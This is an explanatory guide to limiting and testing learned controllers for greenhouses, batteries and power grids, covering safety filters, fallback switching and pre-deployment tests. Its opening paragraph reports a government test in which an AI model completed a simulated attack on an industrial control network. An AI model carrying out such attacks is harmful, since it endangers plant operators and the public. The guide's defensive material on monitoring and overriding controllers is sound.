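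AI systems are also getting better at carrying out attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests them on a simulated industrial control network, where a complete attack takes seven steps. In results published in March 2026, the best model released up to February completed fewer than two steps on average. In May, the institute reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so these results do not show that it could disable a well-defended plant. But operators should not assume that a small farm or a little-known type of controller is safe because attacking it would take an expert too long.

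### Defences and what they cost

Using different policies across a fleet limits the effect of a flaw in any one policy. If four policies each run a quarter of the 100,000 batteries, a flaw in one switches off 125 MW instead of 500 MW, but the owner has to test and maintain all four. The benefit also depends on how different the policies are, since those trained in the same simulator can share its errors. Data centres use several designs of backup power supply, yet many centres left the grid together because the designs were all sensitive to voltage.

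Random delays slow down a synchronised response. If each battery waits a random time of up to ten minutes before responding to a new price, the 500 MW moves at less than 1 MW per second, and the grid's secondary control has time to adjust. If an operator notices a mistake after two minutes and can cancel the command, only about 100 MW will have moved. If nobody cancels it, the whole 500 MW still moves. Emergency reserve has to respond within seconds, so owners can apply the delay to price changes and updates but not to emergency response.

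Staggered updates limit how many machines receive a flawed version before someone finds the flaw. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed the need for them on 19 July 2024, when it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it in less than an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. If the supplier of the 100,000 batteries had updated 1,000 of them first, a similar mistake would have affected 5 MW.

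When an update repairs a security hole, waiting between stages leaves the remaining machines exposed. Waiting also reveals only the flaws that appear before the next stage. For example, a greenhouse policy released to a few sites in May and to all of them in June will not have been tested in frost.

Local limits protect equipment when the network fails or sends a harmful command. A separate thermostat can turn on the heat when a greenhouse gets too cold, regardless of commands from the learned policy or the supplier's server. A battery's local controller can prevent it from switching between charging and discharging more than a few times an hour. These limits need their own sensors and power, and changing them may require a site visit. They also reduce profit, because a strictly limited battery will miss some of the price changes it could have used.

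The limits themselves can cause many machines to fail at once if every machine has the same one. The data centres in Virginia were following local limits that protected their computers, and the grid lost 3,800 MW of demand as a result. PJM had seen similar behaviour from wind and solar equipment, which disconnected during minor disturbances until the industry began to agree on wider settings. The owner of a large fleet should therefore agree disconnection and reconnection settings with the grid operator, so that the machines stay connected through brief faults and do not all reconnect at once.

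## Deciding what the controller may do

An operator should decide how much authority a learned controller will have before buying or training one. The answer determines which product is suitable, what other equipment it needs, and sometimes whether a learned controller belongs there at all. For one greenhouse, the grower and the person who maintains the heating can do the work on paper. A grid company will need its protection engineers and control-room staff as well. The steps are:

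1. List the harms that matter, including harm to people and animals.
2. For each harm, find the actions that could cause it, including no action.
3. Estimate the time to harm, which runs from a wrong action or a stopped controller to damage that nobody can undo.
4. Compare that time with how long a person needs to notice, understand and act.
5. Fix the controller's authority, its operating envelope and the fallback.

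### Tracing harms back to actions

Operators can find dangerous commands more easily by starting from a harm than from a list of software faults, because a dangerous command often looks ordinary. A crop can freeze because the controller sets the heating too low, opens the vents, leaves the energy screen open or sends no command. Some actions are dangerous only in combination, so the list of dangerous actions should include pairs such as closed vents and a high dose of carbon dioxide.

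This exercise also shows which connections the controller does not need. A controller with no connection to the carbon dioxide valve cannot release too much of the gas into the greenhouse, however badly it was trained.

### Estimating the time to harm

Simple physics often gives a good enough estimate. When its heating stops, a greenhouse cools roughly according to

T(t) = Tₒ + (T₀ − Tₒ)e^(−t/τ)

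where T₀ is the starting temperature indoors, Tₒ is the temperature outdoors, and τ (tau) is a time constant that depends on the building. The time until the crop reaches a damaging temperature T_d is therefore

t = τ ln[(T₀ − Tₒ) / (T_d − Tₒ)]

Suppose τ is one hour, the greenhouse starts at 18 °C, and the grower treats 2 °C as the point of no return. Without heating, the greenhouse reaches 2 °C in 71 minutes if it is −5 °C outside, but in only 40 minutes at −15 °C. The grower should plan for the colder night. To estimate τ, the grower can switch off the heating on a mild night, let the pipes cool, and time the next degree of cooling. If it is 3 °C outside and the air takes four minutes to fall from 18 to 17 °C, τ is about an hour, though wind shortens it.

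A person can serve as the safeguard only if harm takes longer to occur than the person needs to notice the problem, understand it and act, plus the time the equipment needs to respond. At −15 °C, an alarm set to 12 °C sounds 12 minutes after the heating stops and leaves 28 minutes before the crop is lost. If the grower needs 5 minutes to wake and read the alarm, 15 to reach the greenhouse and 5 to find the fault, and the heat takes another 10 to arrive, the response takes 35 minutes, which is too long. Setting the alarm to 16 °C leaves about 36 minutes, only about one more than the response takes. This greenhouse therefore needs a device that turns on the heat automatically.

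### Why switching off is often unsafe

A grid or a closed barn continues to change after its controller stops, sometimes faster than anyone can take over. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how little time there can be. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation from the association of European transmission operators, sets out the sequence:

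| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Spain has lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco |

The first and last of these losses were 24 seconds apart. The investigators found a combination of causes, none of them a self-learning controller. Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less, so the voltage rose further. Several large conventional generators also gave less voltage support than the rules required, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Operators had to switch shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power,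 by hand. About 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and they had no time to connect the rest.

A task that is too fast for people is not necessarily suited to a learned policy. If a voltage controller had failed at 12:32:57, nobody could have taken over by hand. The investigators recommended automatic control of the reactors, but a fixed rule may be enough for that.

Poultry farmers have minutes rather than seconds to respond to a failure. University of Tennessee Extension's *Proper Maintenance of Stand-by Generators Is Critical on Commercial Poultry Farms* (2025) warns that a power failure in a fully enclosed house can cause catastrophic losses in less than 15 minutes. University of Kentucky's *Emergency Ventilation* says poultry have 20 to 30 minutes in still air above 97 °F (36 °C). These figures come from practical advice to farmers, not controlled trials, and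 they describe bad conditions. A house of small chicks in cool weather would probably have longer.

The figures do not apply to pigs. *Methods to Prevent Future Severe Animal Welfare Problems Caused by COVID-19*, which discusses emergency killing of herds, states that stopping the ventilation alone does not reliably kill them. But *A Systematic Literature Review on Depopulation Methods for Swine* reports that heat and humidity rise quickly in simulations and case studies, and that experts expect lethal temperatures to cause suffering. A farmer should therefore measure the time to harm as the time until distress begins, not until the first death.

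### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. It concerns operational technology, the computers and networks that measure and move physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out four principles:

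1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how developers build it securely, and train staff accordingly.
2. Consider whether AI suits the task, and examine the data, the vendor's role and the difficulty of fitting the software into existing systems.
3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities, testing and checks against the rules that apply.
4. Build in oversight and failsafe measures, and include the AI system in plans for responding to incidents.

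The second principle advises operators to check whether an established technology already meets the need before they use AI. The US National Security Agency, which co-wrote the guidance, is stricter in its own announcement, advising operators to integrate AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). As an example, the guidance assesses a tool that forecasts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets set in advance, such as 25 per cent less downtime. An operator can use the same method for a controller, but a controller is much harder to assess than a forecasting tool.

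The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also doubt that AI in general is reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial settings. An operator who follows this advice will not give a learned controller any control over emergency stops, gas shut-offs or protection relays.

CISA and its partners want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. They advise operators to set the thresholds for switching in advance, work out how to bypass or replace the AI system, and add the new ways it can fail to their existing safety procedures. They also suggest contracts that let the operator, rather than the vendor, disable AI features.

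The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. This advice is sound when a person has time to intervene. In a 24-second collapse, requiring a person to approve each action only adds delay, so operators should leave tasks that require such fast responses to simple automatic devices and use the learned controller for slower ones.

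The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duties.

### Choosing authority, envelope and fallback

An operator can give a controller one of three levels of authority, or none. At the lowest level, advisory mode, the controller only recommends actions. At the second, it runs in closed loop, but a separate check blocks any action outside a written range. At the third, it acts without that check, which is acceptable only if the operator could afford the financial loss from the worst series of actions it could take.

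Whether the controller should ask a person before acting depends on how often the decision comes up and how long it can wait, as well as how soon it could cause harm. Harvesting a crop is immediately irreversible, but the decision is rare and can wait an hour, so asking a person takes little effort. No grower could approve every change to a heating valve that is adjusted every few minutes all night.

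The operating envelope describes the conditions in which the controller may act, not the actions it may take. For a greenhouse, it might require an outdoor temperature within the range of the training data, fresh readings from every sensor, and a working boiler. If any of these conditions is not met, the fallback takes over.

The handover has to come early enough for the fallback to work. The distance between the handover point and the danger point should be at least

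fastest rate of change × time the fallback needs to take effect

Spain's grid had almost no margin between the highest voltage its rules allowed and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. The 400-kilovolt network could reach 435 kilovolts at times, compared with an upper limit of 420 kilovolts in Portugal. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. According to Power Magazine, some plants had set their protection to disconnect even earlier than the rules allowed.

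The fallback also has to suit the hazard. During the blackout, automatic defence plans disconnected customers as intended, but engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation, and they could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage. For a learned controller, the usual fallbacks are to switch the equipment off, hold the last setting, or hand over to a simpler controller. Holding the last setting can work during a short loss of data, but a heating level chosen at dusk may be far too low by midnight.

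Farm records show that fallbacks can fail. Alabama Extension's *Stop the Economic Drain of Catastrophic Losses in the Poultry Industry* (2020) analysed two years of sudden mass deaths from causes other than disease at several poultry companies' operations. In all, 1,381,622 birds died, and problems with the backup generator or its switches accounted for 45 per cent of the losses. Better maintenance would have prevented most of that 45 per cent.

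Wrong settings can be as harmful as broken equipment. Some pig barns have curtains that drop open when a thermostat detects heat. Pork Business' *Fine tune your backup systems* describes farmers who raise the thermostat setting after false alarms in hot weather and forget to lower it. When the power later fails on a cooler day, the curtains open too late and the pigs suffocate. Mississippi State University Extension's *Protecting Your Commercial Poultry Investment* (2025) calls a mechanical backup for the controller "absolutely essential" and advises farmers to reset the backup's thermostats for every flock.

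### A worked example for a tomato greenhouse

The table applies the method to an imaginary heated greenhouse growing tomatoes in stone wool, where a learned controller sends set points to a conventional climate computer. The heating time comes from the calculation above, for an outdoor temperature of −15 °C. The other times and all the limits are illustrative, and a grower would need to replace them with figures for their own site.

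| Harm | Action that could cause it | Time to harm | Permitted authority | Limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop freezes | Heating too low, or no command, in frost | 40 minutes | Act within limits | Set point between 16 and 22 °C | Separate thermostat opens the heating valve at 14 °C |
| Crop overheats | Vents shut in strong sun | 30 minutes | Act within limits | Vents at least 20% open above 28 °C | Climate computer opens the vents fully at 30 °C |
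| Vents break | Vents wide open in a gale | Seconds | None | Wind rule overrides all other commands | Climate computer closes the vents |
| Plants dry out | No irrigation on a hot day | 3 hours | Act within limits | Watering at least every 90 minutes in daylight, with a daily maximum | Fixed timer |
| Worker is poisoned | Carbon dioxide dosing with people inside | Minutes | Act within limits | 1,000 parts per million, and only when the greenhouse is empty | Separate gas detector shuts the supply |
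| Crop is picked too early | Harvest order | Immediate | Advise | Grower approves every harvest | Leave the crop standing |
| Electricity is wasted | Lamps on at expensive hours | Days | Act alone | None; grower reviews the cost weekly | Fixed lamp timetable |

A single stop button for the whole greenhouse would be a mistake, because shutting off the carbon dioxide supply is safe but shutting off the heating is dangerous.

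The thermostat setting follows from the handover rule. When it is 14 °C indoors and −15 °C outdoors, the greenhouse loses almost half a degree a minute. If the thermostat is set to 14 °C and heat takes ten minutes to arrive, the air falls to between 9 and 10 °C, which leaves a wide margin. A setting of 5 °C would let the air fall just below 2 °C. If the boiler has failed, neither setting helps, and the grower needs a second source of heat.

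Fallbacks can also conflict. On a hot, windy afternoon, the heat rule opens the vents and the wind rule closes them. The wind rule has priority in the table, so the grower needs another way to cool the crop, such as shade screens or fogging.

### Do tight limits remove the benefit of learning?

Tight limits on a learned controller can be expensive and may leave it little room to do better than the old one. In Pan and colleagues' grid simulation, the safety penalties more than doubled the daily cost. But the cheaper policy often overloaded lines even in normal conditions, so a real operator could not have achieved all of its apparent saving.

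Other gains remain when the limits are in place. In the small almond orchard trial, the learned policy saved water with its safety check switched on. It let the soil get too dry only in simulation, without the check.

An operator can estimate what each limit costs by simulating the controller with several settings of that limit. A limit that the controller rarely reaches costs little to keep. Suppose a wider temperature band saves 30 cents per square metre over a season, and the crop is worth €40 per square metre. The wider band pays only if it raises the chance of losing the crop by less than 0.75 percentage points.

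Limits can change as evidence accumulates. CISA and its partners expect software thresholds to shift from fixed set points towards detecting unusual behaviour as operators' processes mature. This supports starting with a narrow band and widening it after a winter of good records. A good record does not justify moving a limit that protects against freezing or a voltage trip, because it does not change the temperature at which a crop dies. If the controller pays for itself only by crossing those limits, the operator should buy a conventional one.

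## Keeping every action within safe limits

To enforce a written limit, engineers can discourage violations while training the policy, restrict the policy's form so that it cannot destabilise the equipment, or add separate software that checks the policy's actions during operation. The table lists the main methods, roughly from the weakest guarantee to the strongest.

| Method | What it guarantees | What the guarantee depends on |
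|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Nothing | – |
| Constrained training | An average total of violations close to a chosen budget | Conditions in service that match those in training |
| Filter that simulates each action | No violation at the next step | A correct model, correct readings and an available safe action |
| Control barrier function | No violation at any later step | The same, plus a true bound on disturbances |
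| Policy stable by design | The system settles after a disturbance | The physical equations behind the proof |
| Switch to a fallback controller | No violation, whatever the policy does | A proven fallback and an early enough switch |

The order is only rough, because a stable system can still exceed its limits. A stable voltage settles after a disturbance but may leave its permitted range before it settles.

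### Penalties and constrained training

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step, so that the policy trains on

r − λc

where r is the ordinary reward, c is the size of the violation, and λ (lambda) is the price per unit of violation. The developer has to guess λ, and a price high enough to deter violations may leave the policy too cautious to be worth using.

Penalising a controller for breaking safety limits does not guarantee that it will stay within them, however large the penalty. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, warn that a policy can behave reasonably in training and still destabilise a grid in testing, because training covers a limited number of situations. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, compare the guarantees that different methods offer and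 list "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the equipment.

Constrained training replaces the guessed price with a budget for violations. The problem becomes

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected return of policy π, J_c is its expected total of violations, and d is the budget. The training algorithm combines the two in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

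L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

It then alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current price, and it adjusts the price according to

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d))

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while violations exceed the budget and falls when they drop below it, so nobody has to guess it.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried this on a simulated lettuce greenhouse over 40 days of Dutch winter weather. They set a budget of 0.7 for a weighted sum of violations of the temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide limits.

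| Training method | Total violations | Profit, € per square metre |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalties | 0.858 | 3.78 |
| Constrained | 0.695 | 3.54 |
| Constrained, with a different type of network and time-of-day inputs | 0.698 | 3.89 |

The study's main claim of 19 per cent fewer violations and 3 per cent more profit comes from comparing the first and last rows. But in the middle row, the constraint by itself reduced profit by about 6 per cent. The new network and inputs, which the policy with fixed penalties lacked, recovered the loss. The 3 per cent gain is also smaller than the reported spread of almost 4 percentage points.

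The budget covers a total, so it does not limit how bad any one violation can be. If every half-hour counted equally, a policy that used the whole 0.7 on excess heat could hold the greenhouse one degree above the 20 °C limit for 70 hours, or ten degrees above it for seven. The published formula also gives later violations less weight. At the study's discount factor of 0.98, a violation five days ahead counts less than 1 per cent as much as the same violation now, so a buyer should ask how a vendor calculates the total.

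The total is also an average over simulated runs. Two other versions of the constrained policy averaged 0.710 and 0.712, slightly over budget. Every policy had a perfect six-hour weather forecast. Once training ends, λ has no further effect, and nothing checks what the policy does in a real greenhouse.

### Filters that simulate each action

A safety filter, also called a shield, is a separate check that passes, alters or blocks each action before it reaches the equipment. The usual version works in three steps:

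1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter uses a model of the equipment to calculate what the action would do.
3. If the result stays within the limits, the filter passes the action. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest safe action or a default.

Malik built such a filter for the Grid2Op simulator. It blocks any action that would load a line above 98 per cent of its limit at the next step. Engineers train the policy without reference to the filter, so they can retrain the policy without changing the filter.

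The filter needs correct readings and a model that is both accurate and fast. Malik could use the simulator itself as the model, so the filter's predictions were unusually good. A control room would instead need a fast approximation of the real grid.

Checking only one step ahead can also miss violations. Hot pipes keep warming a greenhouse after the valve closes, so an action that looks safe for the next ten minutes can make a violation unavoidable in the ten minutes after that. A predictive safety filter looks further ahead and allows an action only if it can also find a sequence of later actions that keeps the system within its limits. The filter uses model predictive control to check actions, and *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) surveys this approach. Most versions leave a margin for errors in the model.

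### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the long search by making the controller slow down as it approaches a limit. The function measures the remaining margin, and a rule restricts how fast that margin may shrink.

Suppose a greenhouse must stay at or below 30 °C, and its temperature changes at each step according to

T_next = T + 0.5u + w

Here u is the heating command, with negative values for cooling, and w is warming from the sun and other causes outside the controller's command. The margin is h = 30 − T. The filter lets it shrink by no more than half per step:

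h_next ≥ 0.5h

At 28 °C, the temperature is 2 degrees below the limit. At least 1 degree of margin must remain after the next step, so the temperature may rise to at most 29 °C. If the filter uses w = 0.4, then 28 + 0.5u + 0.4 must not exceed 29, so the command u can be at most 1.2. When the policy outputs 3, the filter reduces the command to 1.2.

A filter that compared only the next temperature with the limit would have allowed the request, because it leads to 29.9 °C. One step later, the sun alone would have pushed the greenhouse to 30.3 °C. The barrier rule prevents this by cutting the heat earlier. The factor of 0.5 is a design choice. A factor of 0.9 would let the temperature rise by only 0.2 degrees from 28 °C, and a factor of 0 would turn the rule into the one-step check.

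The table gives the highest permitted command, (30 − T) − 2w, at several temperatures.

| Temperature now | Highest permitted next temperature | Highest command if w is 0.4 | Highest command if w is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | 27 °C | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| 26 °C | 28 °C | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 28 °C | 29 °C | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| 29 °C | 29.5 °C | 0.2 | −2.0 |

If the filter's bound on w is 0.4 but the true warming is 1.5, a command of 1.2 takes the greenhouse from 28 °C to 28 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 30.1 °C. This breaks the limit even though the filter applied its rule correctly, because the guarantee holds only when w stays within the bound. With the correct bound, the filter would have called for cooling.

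### Policies that are stable by design

Some grid controllers must act within a fraction of a second, which leaves little time for checking. Engineers can instead restrict the form of the policy so that training can produce only stable policies.

When a battery helps control grid frequency, conventional droop control changes its output in proportion to the frequency error, which gives a straight line on a graph. Cui and colleagues proved that a learned curve can replace the line if it passes through zero and always rises with the error, so that the battery always counteracts the error and responds more strongly when it is larger. They built a neural network that has this shape whatever weights it learns in training.

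The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling until the system comes to rest. It does not depend on exact line data or on how the lines connect, which removes a common source of error. But it assumes constant voltages, lines without losses, and phase angles that differ by less than 90 degrees between neighbouring nodes.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, apply a similar idea to voltage. Their policy φ reads the local voltage v, and neighbouring voltages where a data link exists, and chooses a target for reactive power. The inverter, which connects solar panels or a battery to the grid, then moves part of the way from its present output q:

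q_next = q + ε(φ(v) − q)

Since the new output lies between two permitted values, it can never leave the inverter's range. For stability, the policies must together lower reactive power as voltage rises, and the step ε must be less than both 1 and

2 / (1 + L²‖X‖²)

where L measures how sharply the policy reacts to voltage and ‖X‖ measures how strongly voltage reacts to reactive power. If the product of L and ‖X‖ is 2, for example, the inverter must move less than 40 per cent of the way at each step. A more aggressive policy therefore has to move more slowly.

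This proof uses a simplified, linear model. On a real grid, stability holds only near the normal operating point, and Yuan and colleagues have not calculated how near. They also assume that active power barely changes while the voltages settle. In the Spanish blackout, plants shed hundreds of megawatts within seconds, so that assumption might well have failed then.

A stable controller can still break a safety limit. In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to control frequency in a microgrid, which is a small grid that can run on its own. The network copied an optimiser that uses as little extra wind power as possible to keep frequency above a set minimum. The optimiser therefore lets frequency fall almost exactly to the minimum, and small copying errors pushed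 some of the network's runs slightly below it, even though all of those runs were stable. Kamal and colleagues suggest training with a stricter limit to leave room for such errors.

They also trained a simpler, linear controller without a stability condition. It kept the first dip in frequency within the limit, so it would have passed a test that ended after that dip, but the frequency then swung further and further from normal.

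A policy without a proof may still perform well. In *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to adjust how easily current flows through each line of a simplified British grid. Across 105 single-line faults, the policy reduced frequency fluctuations by an average of 53 per cent, though it made one minor fault slightly worse. These results cover only the faults they tested, and they left simultaneous faults for later work.

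Engineers can also confine learning to one part of a conventional design. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) describes a controller in which a conventional framework restores frequency at the lowest cost, and a neural network whose output rises with its input improves the response during the recovery.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The strongest guarantee comes from a simple fallback controller that engineers have proved safe. A switch hands control to it before the learned policy can take the system outside safe limits, so engineers don't need to prove anything about the policy itself. Researchers call this the Simplex architecture.

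In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) applied it to a solar inverter. A neural network controls the voltage, with droop control as the fallback. The design depends on recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. A barrier function h is positive only in such states. At each step, the switch predicts the value of h one step ahead if the inverter carries out the network's command. It hands control to the fallback if

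predicted h − largest possible prediction error ≤ 0

It also does so if any measurement could leave its allowed range during the step.

Control returns to the network only when h is large enough to stay positive for several steps at its current rate of change. If h changes by 0.3 per step, a five-step rule requires h to be at least 1.5, so the network may resume control when h is 2. Without such a rule, control could pass back and forth at every step.

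Damare and colleagues report that the system stayed safe in a detailed real-time simulation even when they attacked the neural network. This is the method's main attraction, because the network can be badly trained, out of date or compromised. But the fallback works only if its readings are accurate and the system starts in a recoverable state. The allowance for prediction error covers approximations in the calculation, but not a wrong model of the microgrid.

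Simpler versions use a threshold. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) describes one that interrupts a learning controller when the system passes an activation threshold and lets a basic feedback controller act until the learning controller can safely resume. The almond orchard trial used a similar check.

### How filters fail

Sometimes no available action passes the filter. In the temperature example, a greenhouse with no cooling cannot satisfy the barrier rule above 29.2 °C, because even with the heating off, the assumed warming uses up more than half the margin. Malik's filter replaces a blocked action with no action, and the paper describes no check that doing nothing is safe. If a line is already overloaded, doing nothing may let it trip. The developer should therefore specify in advance what happens when no action passes. The filter might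 choose the action that violates the rule least, sound an alarm and hand over to the fallback.

A filter can also be slower than the process it protects. Suppose it checks each proposed switch against the loss of any of 180 lines, and each calculation takes 50 milliseconds. The full check takes nine seconds, which is fast enough for a controller that acts every five minutes but too slow for frequency control. Approximation can shorten the check. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) reports that, in simulations of building temperature control, an approximate filter cut computing time by a factor of up to 100 and held the temperature about as well. The operator still needs to set a deadline after which the fallback acts without waiting for the filter.

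A wrong model is harder to notice because the filter appears to be working. Suppose the true warming in the example is always 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the policy always requests more heat than the filter allows. Starting at 28 °C, the temperature rises to 29.1, 29.65, 29.93 and 30.06 °C. An error of 0.1 °C per step therefore breaks the limit in four steps.

Operators should therefore set the bound on w from the largest unexplained warming in their records, not the average, which would be far too low, and add an allowance for weather not in the records. Statistical estimates of the uncertainty do not remove the problem, because they can be overconfident when the model has the wrong form, as Schoellig and colleagues note for one such method. Using the same simulator to train the policy and run the filter is also risky, because one error can then affect both.

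Finally, a policy can come to depend on its filter. If developers train it with the filter on and no penalty for blocked actions, nothing in the training discourages it from proposing dangerous ones. The filter then determines many of the actions taken, although nobody designed it to run the equipment well. If the filter fails, the policy's dangerous actions can reach the equipment.

The number of blocked actions shows how much a policy depends on the filter. Malik's filter blocked about 24 actions per run from a plain policy, and fewer than one from a two-layer policy, when a line was forced out of service on a small grid. When Malik moved the two-layer policy to a larger grid without retraining, the filter blocked about 10 to 12 actions in every 200 steps. Operators can therefore treat a rising count as a possible sign that conditions have moved away from those in training. Developers can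 reduce the dependence by subtracting a little reward for each blocked action, and can measure it by running the policy in simulation with the filter off.

### When model predictive control is the better choice

An operator who can build a good predictive filter already has much of what model predictive control needs. Model predictive control chooses the action itself, so there is no policy to train, audit or retrain. But the filter can use a smaller model, because it has to predict only the quantities that have limits. A greenhouse filter, for instance, needs to predict temperature but not the growth or price of lettuce.

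Evidence from greenhouses favours using model predictive control alone when there is time to compute a long plan. Msaad and colleagues found that guidance from a learned policy no longer helped model predictive control once it planned more than four hours ahead, at least when the greenhouse model was exact. A controller that acts every half-hour will often have time to compute such a plan. The evidence is indirect, because they did not test a learned policy with a separate filter.

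Model predictive control does not guarantee that the climate stays within its limits either, so a greenhouse run this way still needs its separate thermostat. Msaad and colleagues penalised violations of the climate limits within the search, because uncertainty made strict enforcement impossible. In the uncertain simulations, they planned for a maximum humidity of 78 per cent to reduce violations of the real limit of 80 per cent.

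The case for learned control is stronger in fast frequency control. Cui and colleagues point out that model predictive control needs dependable real-time communication and computing, which much of the grid lacked when they wrote. According to Kamal and colleagues, the computing load generally confines model predictive control to the slower, secondary stage of frequency control. A trained network responds almost at once. But the main alternative at that speed is droop control, which is cheap and familiar, so a buyer should ask how much a learned response curve improves on a well-tuned linear droop response.

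TenneT's exact search for switching plans shows that a huge number of possible actions is not in itself a strong reason to use learned control. Learned control with a filter is worth considering when such a search cannot finish in time, a simple check can still catch the dangerous actions, and the policy keeps a clear advantage with the filter on.

Operators can also use learning without giving a learned policy direct control of the equipment. Schoellig and colleagues describe software that learns the best settings for a conventional controller from a few trials on the real equipment, so the controller keeps its known structure and properties. For greenhouses, Msaad and colleagues suggest that a grower's own rules could replace the learned policy as a guide for model predictive control, though they have not tested this.

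## Testing a controller before it is connected

An operator can find many of a learned controller's faults before the controller sends a command to real equipment. The table lists six tests, roughly in order of cost. A controller that fails one test should go back to its developer before anyone pays for the next test. The safety filter and the fallback should run during the tests, and the controller already in service should be tested under the same conditions for comparison.

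| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | Crashes, absurd commands, trouble with missing readings | What would have followed a different action |
| Simulation of normal days | Average cost, common violations of limits | Rare events, errors in the simulator |
| Forced faults | The response to each fault on the list | The response to faults nobody listed |
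| Search for the worst case | A specific situation that the controller handles badly | That nothing worse exists |
| Unseen grids or seasons | Whether the policy relies on details of its training | The response to conditions that the new grid or season also lacks |
| Real control hardware, simulated plant | Delays, wiring and unit errors, failed restarts | Errors in the plant model |

### Replay and simulated normal days

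In a replay, engineers feed recorded measurements to the controller and log the commands it would have sent. A grower can replay a whole winter in an afternoon and look at every hour when the proposed heating differed sharply from the actual heating. Engineers should keep missing, stuck and late readings in the data, because the controller will receive them in service too.

A replay of recorded data cannot show how well the controller's actions would have worked. If the controller proposes closing the heating valve at 2 a.m. on a frosty night, the recorded temperature stays at 18 °C because the real valve was open. The controller's next input therefore does not reflect its own action.

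The test data should come from a continuous period that the developer set aside before training. Randomly chosen readings make the test too easy, because a reading taken five minutes before or after a training example is nearly identical to it.

A simulator does respond to the controller's actions, so engineers can measure costs and violations. The number of runs limits what they can conclude. If n independent runs contain no failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

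(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

A controller that runs for a thousand simulated days without a failure could therefore still fail three times per thousand days, or about once a year. The real uncertainty is larger because the formula assumes the simulator is correct and its days are as varied as real ones.

### Forced faults and an unfamiliar grid

Rare faults seldom turn up in a simulation by chance, so engineers have to cause them. In a simulated grid, they disconnect each important line in turn. In a simulated greenhouse, they can hold a temperature reading constant, stop the boiler or cut the data link on the coldest night.

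Malik's single-author study of April 2026 used both forced faults and an unfamiliar grid, entirely in the Grid2Op simulator. Malik trained policies on a 14-node grid. According to the paper's appendix, these policies could only disconnect a single line or do nothing. The plain policy chose these actions directly. In the two-layer design, an upper policy chose a goal for the grid's layout and a lower layer carried it out. The filter was Malik's one-step check, which replaces a rejected action with no action.

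Each run ended when the grid collapsed or after 200 five-minute steps, which is less than 17 hours. The figures are averages over 30 runs for normal conditions and 20 for the outage test.

| Conditions | Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak line loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 14 nodes | Plain policy | 164 | 92% | – |
| Normal, 14 nodes | Plain policy with filter | 188 | 89% | – |
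| Line outage, 14 nodes | Plain policy | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Line outage, 14 nodes | Plain policy with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Line outage, 14 nodes | Two-layer policy with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Plain policy | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Filter alone | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Two-layer policy alone | 200 | 98% | 0 |
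| Larger grid, no retraining | Two-layer policy with filter | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

After an outage, the policy survived three times as long with the filter as without it. The paper describes safety as a hard guarantee, but the filter did not keep the lines within their limits. Peak loading averaged 114 per cent, above the filter's threshold of 98 per cent. This is probably because the outage itself overloaded lines and doing nothing left them overloaded.

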